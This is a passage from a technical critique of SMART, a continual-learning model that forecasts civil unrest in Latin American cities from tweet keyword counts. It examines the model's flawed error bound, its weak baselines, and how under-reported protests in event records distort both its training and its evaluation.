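Once a keyword has no connections left, SMART can delete that keyword's counts from the stored examples without changing the network's current forecasts. A buffer of 300 full examples, each with counts for 923 keywords, holds 276,900 counts. If the network uses only 120 keywords, the same space holds about 2,300 examples.

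The deletion can cause problems later. Suppose people in the first city often complain about petrol without protesting. The network stops using "gasolina", and SMART deletes the word's counts from that city's stored days. In a later city, complaints about petrol do come before protests, so the network gives "gasolina" a large weight. The first city's quiet days contained the word many times and should count against that weight, but the stored versions no longer include it. The network can then issue false alarms in the first city while its error on the stored examples stays the same, so even a strictly enforced constraint would not detect the problem.

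### Protecting important connections

A sparsity penalty can also make forgetting worse. In the earlier example with two cities, training on city A gave "march" a weight of 0.4 and "strike" 0.2. City B had no tweets about strikes, so its data alone would leave the weight of "strike" unchanged. But if a sparsity penalty shrinks each weight by 0.05 per step, that weight reaches zero after four steps, even though city B's data contain no evidence that the word is useless.

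The second penalty is meant to prevent this by protecting the network's important connections. Stored examples from city A would help too, because the error on them rises as the weight of "strike" falls. If protection is too weak relative to the first penalty, the network loses words that only a few cities need, and if it is too strong, few keywords drop out and the buffer saves little space.

Gao and colleagues attribute SMART's resistance to noisy data to a "short-term forgetting" mechanism. They base it on background information-gated learning, the idea that people learn a new association more easily when it fits what they already know. The mechanism should matter most when some labels are wrong, and Gao and colleagues tested that separately by deliberately corrupting labels.

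### The algorithm as printed

The published algorithm does not enforce the constraint. It trains on the new city's examples and the stored examples together. The method is therefore ordinary replay with two added penalties and a more compact buffer.

A model with a single weight shows why this matters. Let the input be 1 in both cities, for instance 1,000 tweets containing "protest". In city A this is routine and the label is 0. In city B it comes before a protest and the label is 1. After training on A, the weight w is 0 and A's error is 0. Training on n_B new examples from B and n_A stored examples from A then minimises

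n_A w² + n_B (w − 1)²

which gives w = n_B / (n_A + n_B).

| Method | Stored examples from A | New examples from B | w | Squared error in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 25 | 300 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Replay | 200 | 300 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Constraint enforced | Any number | 300 | 0 | 0 |

With an alert threshold of 0.5, replay produces false alarms in city A in both cases, while the constraint makes the model miss the protests in city B. Neither method can succeed here because no single weight suits both cities. But replay allows A's error to rise, which violates the stated objective, and how much it rises depends on how many of A's examples are in the buffer.

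This means that good results from the printed algorithm can't be evidence for the constraint. But it is not a serious objection to SMART as a practical method, because ordinary replay can do as well as GEM-style constraints when it stores more examples.

### The error bound

Gao and colleagues also offer a theorem intended to limit the error that can arise on earlier tasks. It does not hold as printed.

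A lemma in the argument treats the sparsity penalty as adding the same amount, λ, to every weight. This is a strange description, because a sparsity penalty pushes positive weights down and negative weights up. If every weight did rise by a small λ, the error for an earlier city would change by about λ times the sum of the components of that city's gradient.

The L1 norm of g_k is the sum of the absolute values of its components, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. The L1 norm is never smaller than the L2 norm. One step of the proof reverses this inequality, so the resulting bound can be too low.

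Take a network with four weights, where

g = (−1, −1, −3, −3)

g_k = (3, 3, −1, −1)

The dot product of the two gradients is −3 − 3 + 3 + 3 = 0, so an update along g would pass GEM's check. Raising every weight by λ changes the earlier city's error by (3 + 3 − 1 − 1)λ = 4λ, which exceeds the printed bound of 2.98λ.

The L1 norm of g_k is 8 and the L2 norm is about 4.47. Using the L1 norm raises the bound to 5.33λ, which is high enough. A bound of this kind holds more generally if all components of g are negative. Write a_j for the size of the jth component of g, with a_min and a_max for the smallest and largest. Because g · g_k is at least zero, the sum of a_j g_k,j is at most zero. It follows that

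Σ g_k,j ≤ Σ (1 − a_j/a_max) g_k,j ≤ (1 − a_min/a_max) ‖g_k‖₁

In the example, the last expression is (1 − 1/3) × 8, or 5.33.

Another step of the printed proof assumes that all gradient components have the same sign. If they don't, even the repaired bound can fail. For example, if g = (1, −1) and g_k = (1, 1), the dot product is zero and a_min equals a_max, so the bound is zero. But raising both weights by λ increases the earlier city's error by 2λ.

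The assumption is unrealistic for a forecasting network. It would mean that the new city's forecasts improve either if every weight in the network rises or if every weight falls. Normally some keywords need more weight and others less.

The repaired bound may also be too loose to be useful, because the L1 norm of a vector with 90,000 components can be 300 times as large as its L2 norm. The printed algorithm does not enforce the constraint, so a guarantee that depends on the constraint would not automatically apply to the trained network.

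These problems are in the version that Gao and colleagues posted in May 2021. Gao's *Publications* lists a later version in the journal *Neural Networks* and links to the code. The journal version may correct the proof, and the code should show whether the experiments enforced the constraint. The accuracy results don't depend on the theorem, so they need to be examined separately.

### Five countries and one calendar

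The civil unrest test covers Brazil, Colombia, Mexico, Paraguay and Venezuela, with 10 to 15 large cities in each and one network per country.

In an earlier study, *Incomplete Label Multi-Task Deep Learning for Spatio-Temporal Event Subtype Forecasting*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used the same five countries and the same training and test dates to forecast which group would protest, such as business or education. They included 14 cities in Venezuela and 13 in Colombia, and trained the models for each country's cities together.

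SMART's training period lasts 224 days, but each city has about 300 training examples. With one example per day, at least 76 of the 300 must be copies or artificial examples. Discarding quiet days would reduce the number of examples, so it can't explain the surplus.

The 300 training examples may include many repeats of the same event days. If a city has events on 10 per cent of days, the training period contains about 22 event days. Resampling to 150 event examples and 150 quiet ones would then use each event day nearly seven times on average. The network would have only about 22 different days from which to learn what precedes unrest.

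Copied days also complicate validation, when researchers choose settings such as the strength of a penalty. The 2019 study set aside a random 30 per cent of the training data for this. If SMART's developers had done the same after copying days, many days would have appeared in both the training and validation data, and a network that had memorised them would have scored better in validation than on new days. Splitting the data before copying would have avoided this but left only about 157 different days for training. Gao and colleagues don't report a validation split for SMART, so it is unclear how they chose its settings.

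The test covered only large cities, so it doesn't show how much sharing information between cities helps in small places with few recorded events, where it should help most.

### Accuracy with the original labels

With the GSR labels unchanged, SMART's accuracy ranged from 69.1 per cent in Paraguay to 83.7 per cent in Brazil. The best competing method in each country was either iCaRL or GEM. iCaRL, a 2017 method for learning new classes of images over time, stores examples close to the average of their class and assigns each new case to the class with the nearest average.

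That design fits this task awkwardly. In image experiments, each new task adds new classes, such as lorries after cats. Here every city has the same two classes, event and no event. Tweet counts on an event day in a small city may resemble those of a quiet day in the capital, so iCaRL might have performed better with a separate pair of averages for each city.

A small lead over such rivals could be due to chance. Ten cities and 325 test days give 3,250 forecasts. If two methods disagree on 10 per cent of them, one must lead by about 1.1 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The lead actually needs to be larger, because a national strike affects many cities on the same day, so their results aren't independent.

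Gao and colleagues also list keywords that SMART selected for Brazil. Such a list can reveal that a model relies on irrelevant words. Sensible words would not prove that the model forecasts protests, though, because a model that only detected protests already in progress would probably select many of the same words.

### What always answering no would score

The accuracy figures are hard to judge because Gao and colleagues don't report how many test examples were event days. *Civil Unrest Twitter Data*, a dataset page from the same research group, provides some of the missing information. It describes 923 keyword counts for each city on each of 729 days, from 1 January 2013 to 30 December 2014, and gives the total number of events in each country.

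These totals set an upper limit on the average base rate. With ten cities there are 7,290 city-days. Colombia has 1,287 events, so even if every event took place in one of the ten cities and no two fell on the same city-day, only 17.7 per cent of city-days would have one. Always forecasting no event would therefore be right at least 82.3 per cent of the time with ten cities, and at least 88.2 per cent with 15.

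| Country | Events in two years | SMART's accuracy | Always no, 10 cities | Always no, 15 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 3,417 | 83.7% | at least 53.1% | at least 68.8% |
| Colombia | 1,287 | 81.4% | at least 82.3% | at least 88.2% |
| Mexico | 5,907 | 71.0% | at least 19.0% | at least 46.0% |
| Paraguay | 2,114 | 69.1% | at least 71.0% | at least 80.7% |
| Venezuela | 3,320 | 73.8% | at least 54.5% | at least 69.6% |

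In Colombia and Paraguay, always answering no over the two years would have been more accurate than SMART in its test. The true accuracy of always answering no is probably higher than these minimum figures, because some events took place in other towns and some city-days had several events. This could also affect the comparison in the other three countries.

SMART's test period makes up about 45 per cent of the two years. With 13 Colombian cities, as in the 2019 study, always answering no would drop to SMART's level only if about 61 per cent of the country's events happened in the test period, all in those cities and no two in the same city on the same day. With ten cities, 47 per cent would be enough, which is less far-fetched.

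Gao and colleagues may, however, have resampled the test examples too. If they did this within each city so that half the examples were event days, any constant answer would score 50 per cent. Knowing which city the tweets came from wouldn't help either, since every city would have the same proportion of event days. SMART's scores would then be good evidence of skill.

For Brazil, however, this explanation implies a remarkably good model. If the network's scores for event days and quiet days follow bell curves of equal width, 83.7 per cent accuracy on balanced examples corresponds to an AUC of about 0.92. The logistic version of the best 2015 joint model had an AUC of 0.65 in Brazil on 2013 data. The data differ, and a neural network may have found patterns that the earlier model missed, but so large an improvement would need an explanation. For the other three countries in both studies,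 the same calculation gives AUCs much closer to the earlier figures: 0.78 compared with 0.69 in Mexico, 0.76 with 0.82 in Paraguay, and 0.82 with 0.76 in Venezuela.

If the researchers balanced the test examples across a whole country instead, knowing the city would still help a lot. In the earlier example of a capital with events on 80 per cent of days and nine towns with events on 5 per cent each, the capital has 64 per cent of the event days but only 2.3 per cent of the quiet ones. A model that always predicted an event in the capital and never in the towns would be 81 per cent accurate on a balanced set, without any information about particular days.

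So the same accuracy could be strong evidence of skill or worse than always making the same prediction, depending on how the researchers built the test set. Reporting the success rates for event days and quiet days separately would largely resolve this. The 2019 study did use precision and recall averaged equally across classes. With two classes, always making the same prediction gives an average recall of 0.50, however rare events are.

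The test also lacks a forecast based only on past events. In the earlier example, which used invented rates, repeating yesterday's label was right on 60 per cent of event days and about 96 per cent of quiet ones. On a test set with equal numbers of event and quiet days in each city, this forecast's accuracy would be 78 per cent, higher than SMART's in three of the five countries. GSR events may be less likely to continue from one day to the next in most cities, but the researchers had the labels needed to check this.

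### How much of the stream fits in memory

SMART can store 6 to 10 times as many examples as a method that keeps every keyword count. A buffer the size of 300 full examples can therefore hold 1,800 to 3,000 compressed ones. A country with 10 to 15 cities and 300 examples per city produces only 3,000 to 4,500 examples.

| | Examples in the buffer | Share of a 3,000-example stream | Share of a 4,500-example stream |
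|---|---|---|---|
| Full examples | 300 | 10% | 7% |
| SMART, 6 times as many | 1,800 | 60% | 40% |
| SMART, 10 times as many | 3,000 | 100% | 67% |

SMART may therefore keep from two fifths to all of the training examples, though with fewer keywords. For the last city, it trains on the new data together with much of the data from earlier cities. This is close to joint training, where forgetting is not a problem.

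Copying event days increases SMART's advantage. A country might have 12 cities, each with 22 event days copied to make 150 training examples. A buffer of 300 full examples, filled at random, would hold about 25 examples per city, covering only about ten of that city's 22 event days. A SMART buffer with 200 examples per city would almost certainly contain all 22. SMART would then have kept nearly every event day it trained on, so we could learn little from its accuracy about how to choose what to forget.

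Giving each method the same number of stored counts is a fair way to compare memory efficiency, but the result can't show whether the protective penalty or the rest of SMART's design is better than GEM. It would help to test GEM and ordinary replay with buffers of 1,800 to 3,000 full examples, or to have all the methods store the same reduced set of keywords. If SMART's lead disappeared in either test, the lead probably came from its extra stored examples.

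Ordinary file compression might narrow the gap too. On a typical day, many of the 923 keywords probably don't appear in a smaller city's tweets. If only 100 do, a researcher can store each one's position in the list and its count. This takes 200 numbers instead of 923, so the buffer can hold about 4.6 times as many examples without losing information. The saving would be smaller for a capital where most keywords appear every day.

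The memory limit in this test is artificial, since all the counts would easily fit on an ordinary disk. The experiment can still be useful as a small model of a harder problem, but then the buffer should hold a small share of the stream for every method.

### Separating good learning from good memory

Sparsity can also improve accuracy without affecting how much the network retains from earlier cities. As with LASSO, it can reduce overfitting, in which the network relies on words that preceded a few protests by chance. This can help even if the network trains on only one city. GEM and iCaRL don't include such a penalty in their standard form, so part of any difference in accuracy may come from how well each method learns a city initially. Adding the same penalty to GEM would separate the effect on initial learning from the effect on retention.

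A measure of forgetting for each city would help too. The table below uses invented numbers to show how accurate a method might be on three cities after each stage of training.

| After training on | City 1 | City 2 | City 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City 1 | 80% | – | – |
| City 2 | 74% | 78% | – |
| City 3 | 70% | 75% | 82% |

The final average is 75.7 per cent. Accuracy has fallen by 10 points in the first city and 3 in the second, so backward transfer, the average change on earlier cities, is −6.5 points. A method that scored 75.7 per cent in every city throughout would have the same final average with no forgetting. Gao and colleagues don't report accuracy for each city, so their figures can't show whether SMART forgets less than the other methods or just learns more from each city.

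The order of the cities could also change the result. If the sequence ends with the capital, the final updates come from the city that probably has the most events and tweets. If it ends with a smaller city, the network may lose some of what it learned about the capital. Gao and colleagues don't report varying the order. Testing ten random orders for each country would show how much accuracy depends on the order, and whether SMART's lead is larger than that variation.

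The researchers did not compare SMART with joint training, though they already had a suitable model. Their 2019 study included a "shared-bottom" network, in which all cities share the lower layers and each has its own output layer. Its best F-measure, averaged across types of event, exceeded that of an ordinary neural network by 0.01 to 0.04 in each of the five countries. The improvement was small, but the network would have been a useful baseline for SMART if adapted to make only yes-or-no predictions.

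If joint training had reached 90 per cent accuracy in Brazil, SMART's 83.7 per cent would mean that learning in sequence still lost a lot of accuracy. If joint training had reached about 84 per cent, SMART would have avoided almost all of that loss, as GEM did with rotated digits. SMART could even do better than joint training if its penalties reduced overfitting. That would be a reason to use the penalties when training on all the cities together, too.

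### A sequence of places

Every city has the same training dates, so the network never has to adjust to a later period during training. When it reaches the tenth city, it has already trained on nine other cities' tweets from the same weeks.

This probably makes the sequence easier to learn. When teachers strike across Mexico, people in many cities may use the same hashtags on the same days, so training on one city can reinforce what the network learned from another. A network trained on Mexico in 2013 and then on Brazil in 2014 would have to learn from a new language as well as different protests. It could forget more, even if forgetting is low across cities in one country during one period.

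In the same year, two of SMART's authors worked on a model closer to what a working forecaster needs. *Spatio-Temporal Event Forecasting Using Incremental Multi-Source Feature Learning* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes an online algorithm that updates a forecasting model in real time and can handle new patterns of missing data.

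## Wrong labels in training and in testing

Gao and colleagues call the GSR labels in their five-country test "clean", although newspapers and coders miss many protests. They then deliberately corrupted some of the training labels and measured how far SMART's accuracy fell. The result applies to missed protests only if artificial errors affect a model in the same way as real ones.

### Three kinds of label noise

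Let Z be 1 if a protest took place on a city-day and 0 if none did, and let Y be the label in the event record. With random flips, every label has the same chance ρ of being wrong, whatever the city and whatever happened:

P(Y ≠ Z) = ρ

With class-dependent errors, the chance depends on whether there was a protest:

P(Y = 0 | Z = 1) = ρ₁ and P(Y = 1 | Z = 0) = ρ₀

In a human-coded record such as the GSR, ρ₁ is probably large and ρ₀ close to zero, because coders miss many protests but invent few. The chance of a miss can also depend on the city l and the size s of the protest:

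P(Y = 0 | Z = 1, l, s) = 1 − r(l, s)

Here r is the chance that a protest gets an entry. A model trained on the record learns the chance of an entry, which differs from the true chance of a protest, q, in a different way for each kind of error:

| Kind of error | Chance of an entry | Effect on forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | ρ + (1 − 2ρ)q | Above 0.5 exactly when q is (if ρ < 0.5) |
| Missed events, same rate everywhere | (1 − ρ₁)q | Too low, but in the right order |
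| Missed events, rate varies by city | r(l)q | Order can change |

With enough training data, a model can issue the right alerts even if some labels are flipped at random. If the record misses the same share of protests everywhere, lowering the alert threshold solves most of the problem. Neither more data nor a lower threshold helps when coverage varies by city. Suppose the chance of a protest tomorrow is 20 per cent in the capital and 60 per cent in a remote town, and the record captures 90 per cent of protests in the capital but only 10 per cent in the town. The chance of a recorded protest is then 18 per cent in the capital and 6 per cent in the town, so a model trained on the record wrongly ranks the capital above the town.

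This kind of error seems to occur in Venezuela, one of SMART's five countries. Steinert-Threlkeld and Joo's *MMCHIVED* compiles city-day protest data for Chile and Venezuela from text and images on social media. It contains many more protests in Venezuela than existing datasets do, and slightly more in Chile than ACLED does. The extra events came from small cities far from Caracas and Santiago.

### Corrupting SMART's training labels

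The next table shows SMART's accuracy in per cent at each level of label corruption. The comparison methods are four replay methods, including GSS, that differ in how they choose examples to store. With the original labels, the best of these four beat both GEM and iCaRL in every country.

| Country | SMART, original | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Best rival, original | Best rival, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
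| Brazil | 83.7 | 76.8 | 71.4 | 66.6 | 57.4 | 79.6 | 55.9 |
| Colombia | 81.4 | 74.8 | 70.9 | 65.1 | 57.9 | 77.2 | 54.3 |
| Mexico | 71.0 | 67.6 | 63.5 | 59.3 | 56.6 | 66.9 | 54.3 |
| Paraguay | 69.1 | 66.0 | 62.1 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 54.4 |
| Venezuela | 73.8 | 69.2 | 64.8 | 60.7 | 56.0 | 69.7 | 53.5 |

SMART was the most accurate method in every country at every level of label corruption. Gao and colleagues conclude that it is also the most robust, but the figures don't support this for civil unrest. If SMART resisted wrong labels better than its rivals, its lead should grow as corruption increases. Instead, its average lead over the best rival fell from 3.7 points with the original labels to 2.1 points at 40 per cent corruption. On handwritten digits its lead did grow, from 5 points to 9 at 30 per cent corruption, so the protective mechanism may work there.

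At 40 per cent, SMART's lead in Brazil is 1.4 points, but its accuracy varied by about 2 points between runs and the rival's by nearly 4. With ten runs each, a gap of that size could easily be chance, and the same is true in Paraguay. The leads in Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela are too large for variation between runs to explain.

Gao and colleagues also knew the level of corruption, because they had set it, whereas a working forecaster would not. They used it to tune the strength of the penalty that protects important connections. This tuning mattered because, on the digits, the best strength rose from 0.0001 at 10 per cent corruption to 0.5 at 40 per cent.

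The researchers never define "corruption", and it can't mean flipping the chosen labels in all their tests. Each digit task has two classes, so flipping half of the labels at random would leave nothing to learn, and accuracy should be about 50 per cent. SMART reached 66 per cent at 50 per cent corruption. In a separate digit test, a network with only the protective penalty scored 64 per cent at 70 per cent corruption, where flipping would make most labels wrong. Perhaps the researchers replaced the chosen labels with random ones, half of which would be right by chance. If they did the same with protests, "40 per cent corruption" would mean that about 20 per cent of the labels were wrong.

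### Why a flip is a poor model of an unreported protest

SMART's training set for a city has about 300 examples. If half are event days, flipping 40 per cent of the labels marks 60 event days as quiet and 60 quiet days as event days. The GSR contains many event days wrongly marked as quiet, but few quiet days wrongly marked as event days.

A random label flip is also as likely to remove a march of 50,000 people as a picket of 50. Newspapers are much more likely to miss the picket, so real errors follow a pattern that a model can learn.

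Copying event days makes artificial errors even easier to overcome. Suppose the researchers included seven copies of each event day and then flipped 20 per cent of the labels at random. For 97 per cent of event days, most copies would still have the right label, so the network could learn from the majority. But if a protest is missing from the record, every copy of that day has the wrong label.

Accuracy fell because the researchers corrupted only the training labels and tested the network on the GSR's own labels. A real gap in coverage affects both the training and test periods, so a network that has learned the gap scores higher on the test for reproducing it.

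### Errors in the test labels

Random flips in the test labels lower a good model's measured accuracy. A forecast counts as correct if it is right and the label is right, or if it is wrong and the label is wrong too. If a is the true accuracy and the flips are unrelated to the model's own mistakes, the observed accuracy is

a_obs = (1 − ρ)a + ρ(1 − a) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)a

When one label in ten is wrong, a perfect forecaster scores 90 per cent, and one with a true accuracy of 80 per cent scores 74 per cent. A 5-point lead in true accuracy shrinks to 4 points, but the better model still scores higher on average. Anyone who knows the label error rate ρ can reverse the formula to recover the true accuracy a.

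Protests missing from the record do more damage. Suppose 65 protests take place on 65 different city-days and the record holds 45 of them. A perfect forecaster issues 65 alerts, and 45 match the record. Its measured precision is 45/65, or 69 per cent, although it raised no false alarms. A forecaster that predicted only the 45 recorded protests would get a perfect score, despite missing the other 20.

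Real models fall between these extremes, and scoring them against the record can still rank them in the wrong order. Suppose 40 of the 65 protests were in the capital, and the record includes 35 of them. The other 25 were in small towns, and the record includes 10. An even-handed model predicts 80 per cent of the protests in both places. A coverage model predicts all the protests in the capital but only 20 per cent in the towns. Each model also issues 13 alerts for days without a protest.

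| | Even-handed model | Coverage model |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 65 | 58 |
| Protests caught | 52 | 45 |
| True precision | 80% | 78% |
| True recall | 80% | 69% |
| True F-measure | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Alerts matching the record | 36 | 37 |
| Measured precision | 55% | 64% |
| Measured recall | 80% | 82% |
| Measured F-measure | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The even-handed model scores worse than the coverage model on every measure when checked against the event record, although it would score better on every measure if checked against the unrest that actually occurred. Training on the record produces a coverage model even if nobody intends it, because tweets from towns about marches are seldom followed by an entry in the record.

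Testing on a later period from the same record can't reveal wrong labels. If the record misses the same kinds of protest in both periods, the model scores well by predicting entries in the record, as it was trained to do. A restless town with poor coverage and a peaceful one with good coverage can both have entries on 3 per cent of days, so the record can't be used to tell them apart. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014), a forecasting report that used ICEWS data, acknowledges that researchers can only speculate about the nature of media bias without a reference set of actual events.

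Knowing the direction of a bias is sometimes enough to draw a conclusion. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* compares ACLED's event counts with media coverage in 22 conflict zones to find conflicts that get little attention. It argues that the real gap must be larger than the measured one, because ACLED records too few events where media access is poor. This reasoning works for a forecast's precision but not for its recall. If the record has no false entries, true precision can't be lower than measured precision, but true recall can be higher or lower than measured recall. For example, the coverage model's measured recall is 82 per cent, while its true recall is 69 per cent.

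Changing the record can halve a system's score without changing a single forecast. Compton and colleagues checked their 2,596 forecasts against GDELT as well as against the news events they had collected by hand, using the same rule about date and distance:

| Forecasts from | Number | Matched hand-collected news | Matched GDELT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 2,596 | 46% | 22% |
| Tumblr only | 138 | 41% | 23% |
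| Twitter and Tumblr together | 11 | 64% | 27% |

They suggest that GDELT's reliance on English-language news may be one reason, along with errors in dates and places. Forecasts supported by both platforms did best against either record, though there were only 11 of them. A weak record may therefore still be enough to rank groups of forecasts correctly, but it is a poor guide to how often the forecasts come true.

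### Wrong labels in the replay buffer

Sequential learning gives some wrong labels far more influence than others. Gao and colleagues trained on batches of 50 examples, with 100 updates per batch, so a city with 300 examples takes 600 updates. The algorithm as printed uses the whole buffer in every update. With 12 such cities, an example from the first city that stays in the buffer is therefore used in 6,600 updates for later cities, while one that SMART discards after its own batch is used in only 100.

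When its buffer is full, SMART uses GSS to choose which examples to keep, and GSS can favour wrongly labelled days. If 10 per cent of days are wrongly labelled and those days are three times as likely to be kept as the others, they will make up 25 per cent of the buffer.

Some replay methods prioritize stored examples whose error is about to rise, since this normally means the model is forgetting them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning* that the error on a wrongly labelled example also rises when the model improves. Suppose a town had an unreported march, so the label for that day is 0. Training on later cities raises the model's forecast for the day from 0.3 to 0.7, which is closer to the truth, but the squared error against the label rises from 0.09 to 0.49. The method then replays the example more often,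 which pushes the forecast back down.

A poorly covered city can also distort forecasts for all the others. Take ten cities, each with 100 training days on which tweets announced a march and the march took place. Nine cities have good coverage, and the record holds 90 of their 100 marches. The tenth is a town where it holds 10. If the tweets look the same everywhere, a single model can only learn the average share of such days that have an entry:

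| Training | Share of days with an entry |
|---|---|
| All ten cities together | 82% |
| In sequence, town last, 10 stored days per earlier city | 48% |
| In sequence, town last, 60 stored days per earlier city | 78% |
| In sequence, town first, 10 stored days per earlier city | 86% |

When the buffer is small and the town comes last, the forecast drops just below 50 per cent, so a model with a 50 per cent threshold would stop issuing alerts for announced marches in all ten cities. SMART's compressed buffer would help with this.

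Experiments with images suggest that wrong labels in an early task do lasting damage. In *ErrorEraser*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2025) put wrong labels in only the first of five tasks. They tried three continual-learning methods and found that the networks forgot the first task faster and learned the later, clean tasks less well. A poorly covered city at the start of the sequence could have a similar effect. My example above doesn't show this effect because it leaves out what the network learns about individual words.

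Wrong labels can also make similar tasks look different. *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (2025) corrupted labels in the first two of 20 image tasks to make the tasks less alike. The usual practice of mixing old examples with new ones then fell further behind a hybrid method that revisits some old tasks separately. Similarly, a model might treat tweets from a town with poor newspaper coverage as if they meant something different, when only the coverage differs.

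### Remedies and their assumptions

One remedy is positive-unlabelled learning, which treats a missing entry as unknown instead of as proof that there was no protest. It trains a model on known positives and on examples that could be positive or negative, which suits a record with few false entries. In its simplest form, the model estimates the chance of an entry and divides it by r, the share of protests that get one, to give the chance of a protest.

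Dividing by r works if r is known and the same for every protest. In the example with 65 protests, r is 0.69 overall, 0.875 in the capital and 0.4 in the towns. If the chance of an entry is 20 per cent, dividing by the overall r gives the capital and the towns the same 29 per cent chance of a protest. The correct chances are 23 per cent in the capital and 50 per cent in the towns.

Checking such a model is also hard. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025), a benchmark study, found that many of these algorithms use known negatives to choose their settings, which users in this situation don't have. It also warns that the unlabelled data can contain a smaller share of positives than the full data. Suppose 65 of 650 city-days have a protest, a rate of 10 per cent. If 45 of those protests are recorded and set apart as positives, only 20 of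 the remaining 605 days have a protest, or 3.3 per cent. An algorithm that assumes the unlabelled days are typical of all days will get their protest rate wrong unless researchers correct for the difference.

Combining records makes it possible to estimate how many events are missing. Cook, Blas and colleagues (2017), in *Two Wrongs Make a Right*, use several overlapping news sources to correct for under-reporting in yes-or-no data. To illustrate the basic idea, suppose two records have no false entries, one lists 45 protests, the other lists 39, and 27 appear in both. The second record then includes 60 per cent of the protests in the first. If it also includes 60 per cent of all protests, there were 39/0.6, or 65, in total.

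The calculation assumes that the records miss protests independently. Two records that draw on the same newspapers will overlap more than independent ones would. With 36 shared events instead of 27, the estimate falls to 49 and no longer includes the protests that neither record covers. A record based on social media, like that of Steinert-Threlkeld and Joo, has different gaps from a newspaper record, so it is valuable to pair the two. The social media record is less suitable as the only test of a tweet model, since both will miss towns where few people tweet.

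Merging records can also change old labels. ACLED's *Data Update* (2025) describes the addition of Chilean data from COES, a partner research centre. The third instalment, in February 2026, contained 887 new events and 763 corrections for 2022 and 2023, bringing the total of new events to 2,167. It could have turned a forecast for those years from a false alarm into a hit. ACLED warns that the partial release leaves an artificial gap in coverage until later instalments appear, so a model trained across that gap could treat a change in the record as a change in unrest. Wang and colleagues point to research on probabilistic databases, which can store conflicting reports with a degree of confidence instead of marking each one as true or false.

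Recent continual-learning methods try to find the wrong labels themselves. The table shows accuracy in per cent with and without each method:

| Method | Data | Wrong labels | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ErrorEraser (2025) | Photographs, artificial errors | 50% | 65.1 | 78.3 |
| ErrorEraser (2025) | Web images, real errors | 20% | 52.1 | 53.4 |
| RiCL (2025) | Sentences, artificial errors | 40% | 65.8 (best rival) | 83.8 |
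| SPHERE (2026), added to plain replay | Photographs, artificial errors | 60% | 5.1 | 8.0 |
| SPHERE (2026), added to PuriDivER | Photographs, artificial errors | 60% | 32.2 | 36.2 |

ErrorEraser looks for examples in sparsely populated regions of the network's feature space and makes the network unlearn them. On photographs, it beat two older methods for noisy labels, CNLL and SPR, which both scored about 71 per cent. It also beat the underlying method trained on clean labels, which scored 71 per cent, so part of the gain must come from something other than removing errors. The gain was 13 points with artificial errors but little more than one with real errors. The datasets and error rates differ, but this is a reason to doubt that success against artificial errors carries over to real ones. In protest forecasting, ErrorEraser could also unlearn the first march in a quiet town, because that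 is an unusual example too.

*Reinforced Interactive Continual Learning via Real-time Noisy Human Feedback* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced RiCL, a method that trains a language model to identify relations between the people and things named in a sentence. RiCL accepts a label as correct if the model prefers it to every alternative in two successive checks. At 40 per cent label noise, it came close to the 86.1 per cent score of a model trained on all the tasks together. The summary of results at 40 per cent may somewhat overstate RiCL's lead over its rivals, because it omits the method that came closest at 20 per cent.

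A model that has learned a badly covered town's labels predicts no unrest even after an announcement. This check could then accept the wrong zeros as clean and reject the few correct entries as noise. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned the check for symmetric noise and that it may not handle biased errors.

SPHERE, the method of Sun and colleagues, compares each stored example with similar ones before deciding how often to replay it. If the error rises on one example but not on its neighbours, SPHERE gives that rise less weight. This helps with isolated mistakes, and the gain over plain replay grew from 1.4 points at 20 per cent noise to 2.9 at 60 per cent. PuriDivER, which estimates how trustworthy each stored label is, did far better than plain replay, though it also does extra training on the stored examples. SPHERE's theory assumes that errors in the scores are independent,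 and Sun and colleagues note that systematic corruption can remain. If a newspaper leaves out every march in a town, all the neighbouring examples have the same wrong label, and their agreement makes it look correct.

Researchers can use a hand audit to find protests that newspapers left out, which none of these methods can identify from the record alone. Suppose a system issues 300 alerts, of which 100 match the record. Researchers draw 50 of the 200 apparent false alarms at random and look for evidence in local radio, police logs or dated photographs. If 15 turn out to be real protests, about 60 of the 200 probably are, and the estimate of precision rises from 33 to 53 per cent. With a sample of 50, the plausible range for precision is roughly 46 to 63 per cent. Reading the posts behind the alerts, as Compton and colleagues did, can't replace this audit, because a post about unrest doesn't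 show that a protest took place.

The auditors should not know which model issued an alert, and they should not automatically count "no evidence found" as "no protest". Researchers comparing two models need to audit both, because the model that is better in small towns will have more real protests among its apparent false alarms.

An audit of alerts can't find protests that both the model and the event record missed. Finding those requires checking a sample of days with neither an alert nor an entry. If 3 per cent of such days had a protest, a sample of 200 would contain about six. It may take less work to compile a complete list of protests in a few towns over a month or two from municipal and police files. That would also give a separate estimate of r for each town, which positive-unlabelled learning needs and the event record can't provide.

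## Forecasting forward in time

In SMART's test, the model moves from city to city through the same months. A working forecaster covers every city at once and moves through the calendar, repeating the same cycle each day:

1. Forecast tomorrow's label for each city from today's tweets, and store the forecast.
2. Wait until the event record supplies the label.
3. Score the stored forecast.
4. Update the model with the new label.

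If labels take D days to arrive, a model that makes a forecast on day t can train only on labels for day t − D and earlier. A test that updates the model every evening with that day's label treats D as zero, which is impossible for a record compiled from newspapers.

### One week in one city

Suppose MITRE delivers each month's GSR on the 10th of the following month. (The real GSR was monthly, but this delivery date is invented.) Teachers in a city strike from Tuesday 4 March to Friday 7 March. The coders overlook Thursday at first and add it in May.

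| Day | Forecast | Label on 10 April | Squared error | Label in May | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Tuesday | 0.2 | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Wednesday | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Thursday | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Friday | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
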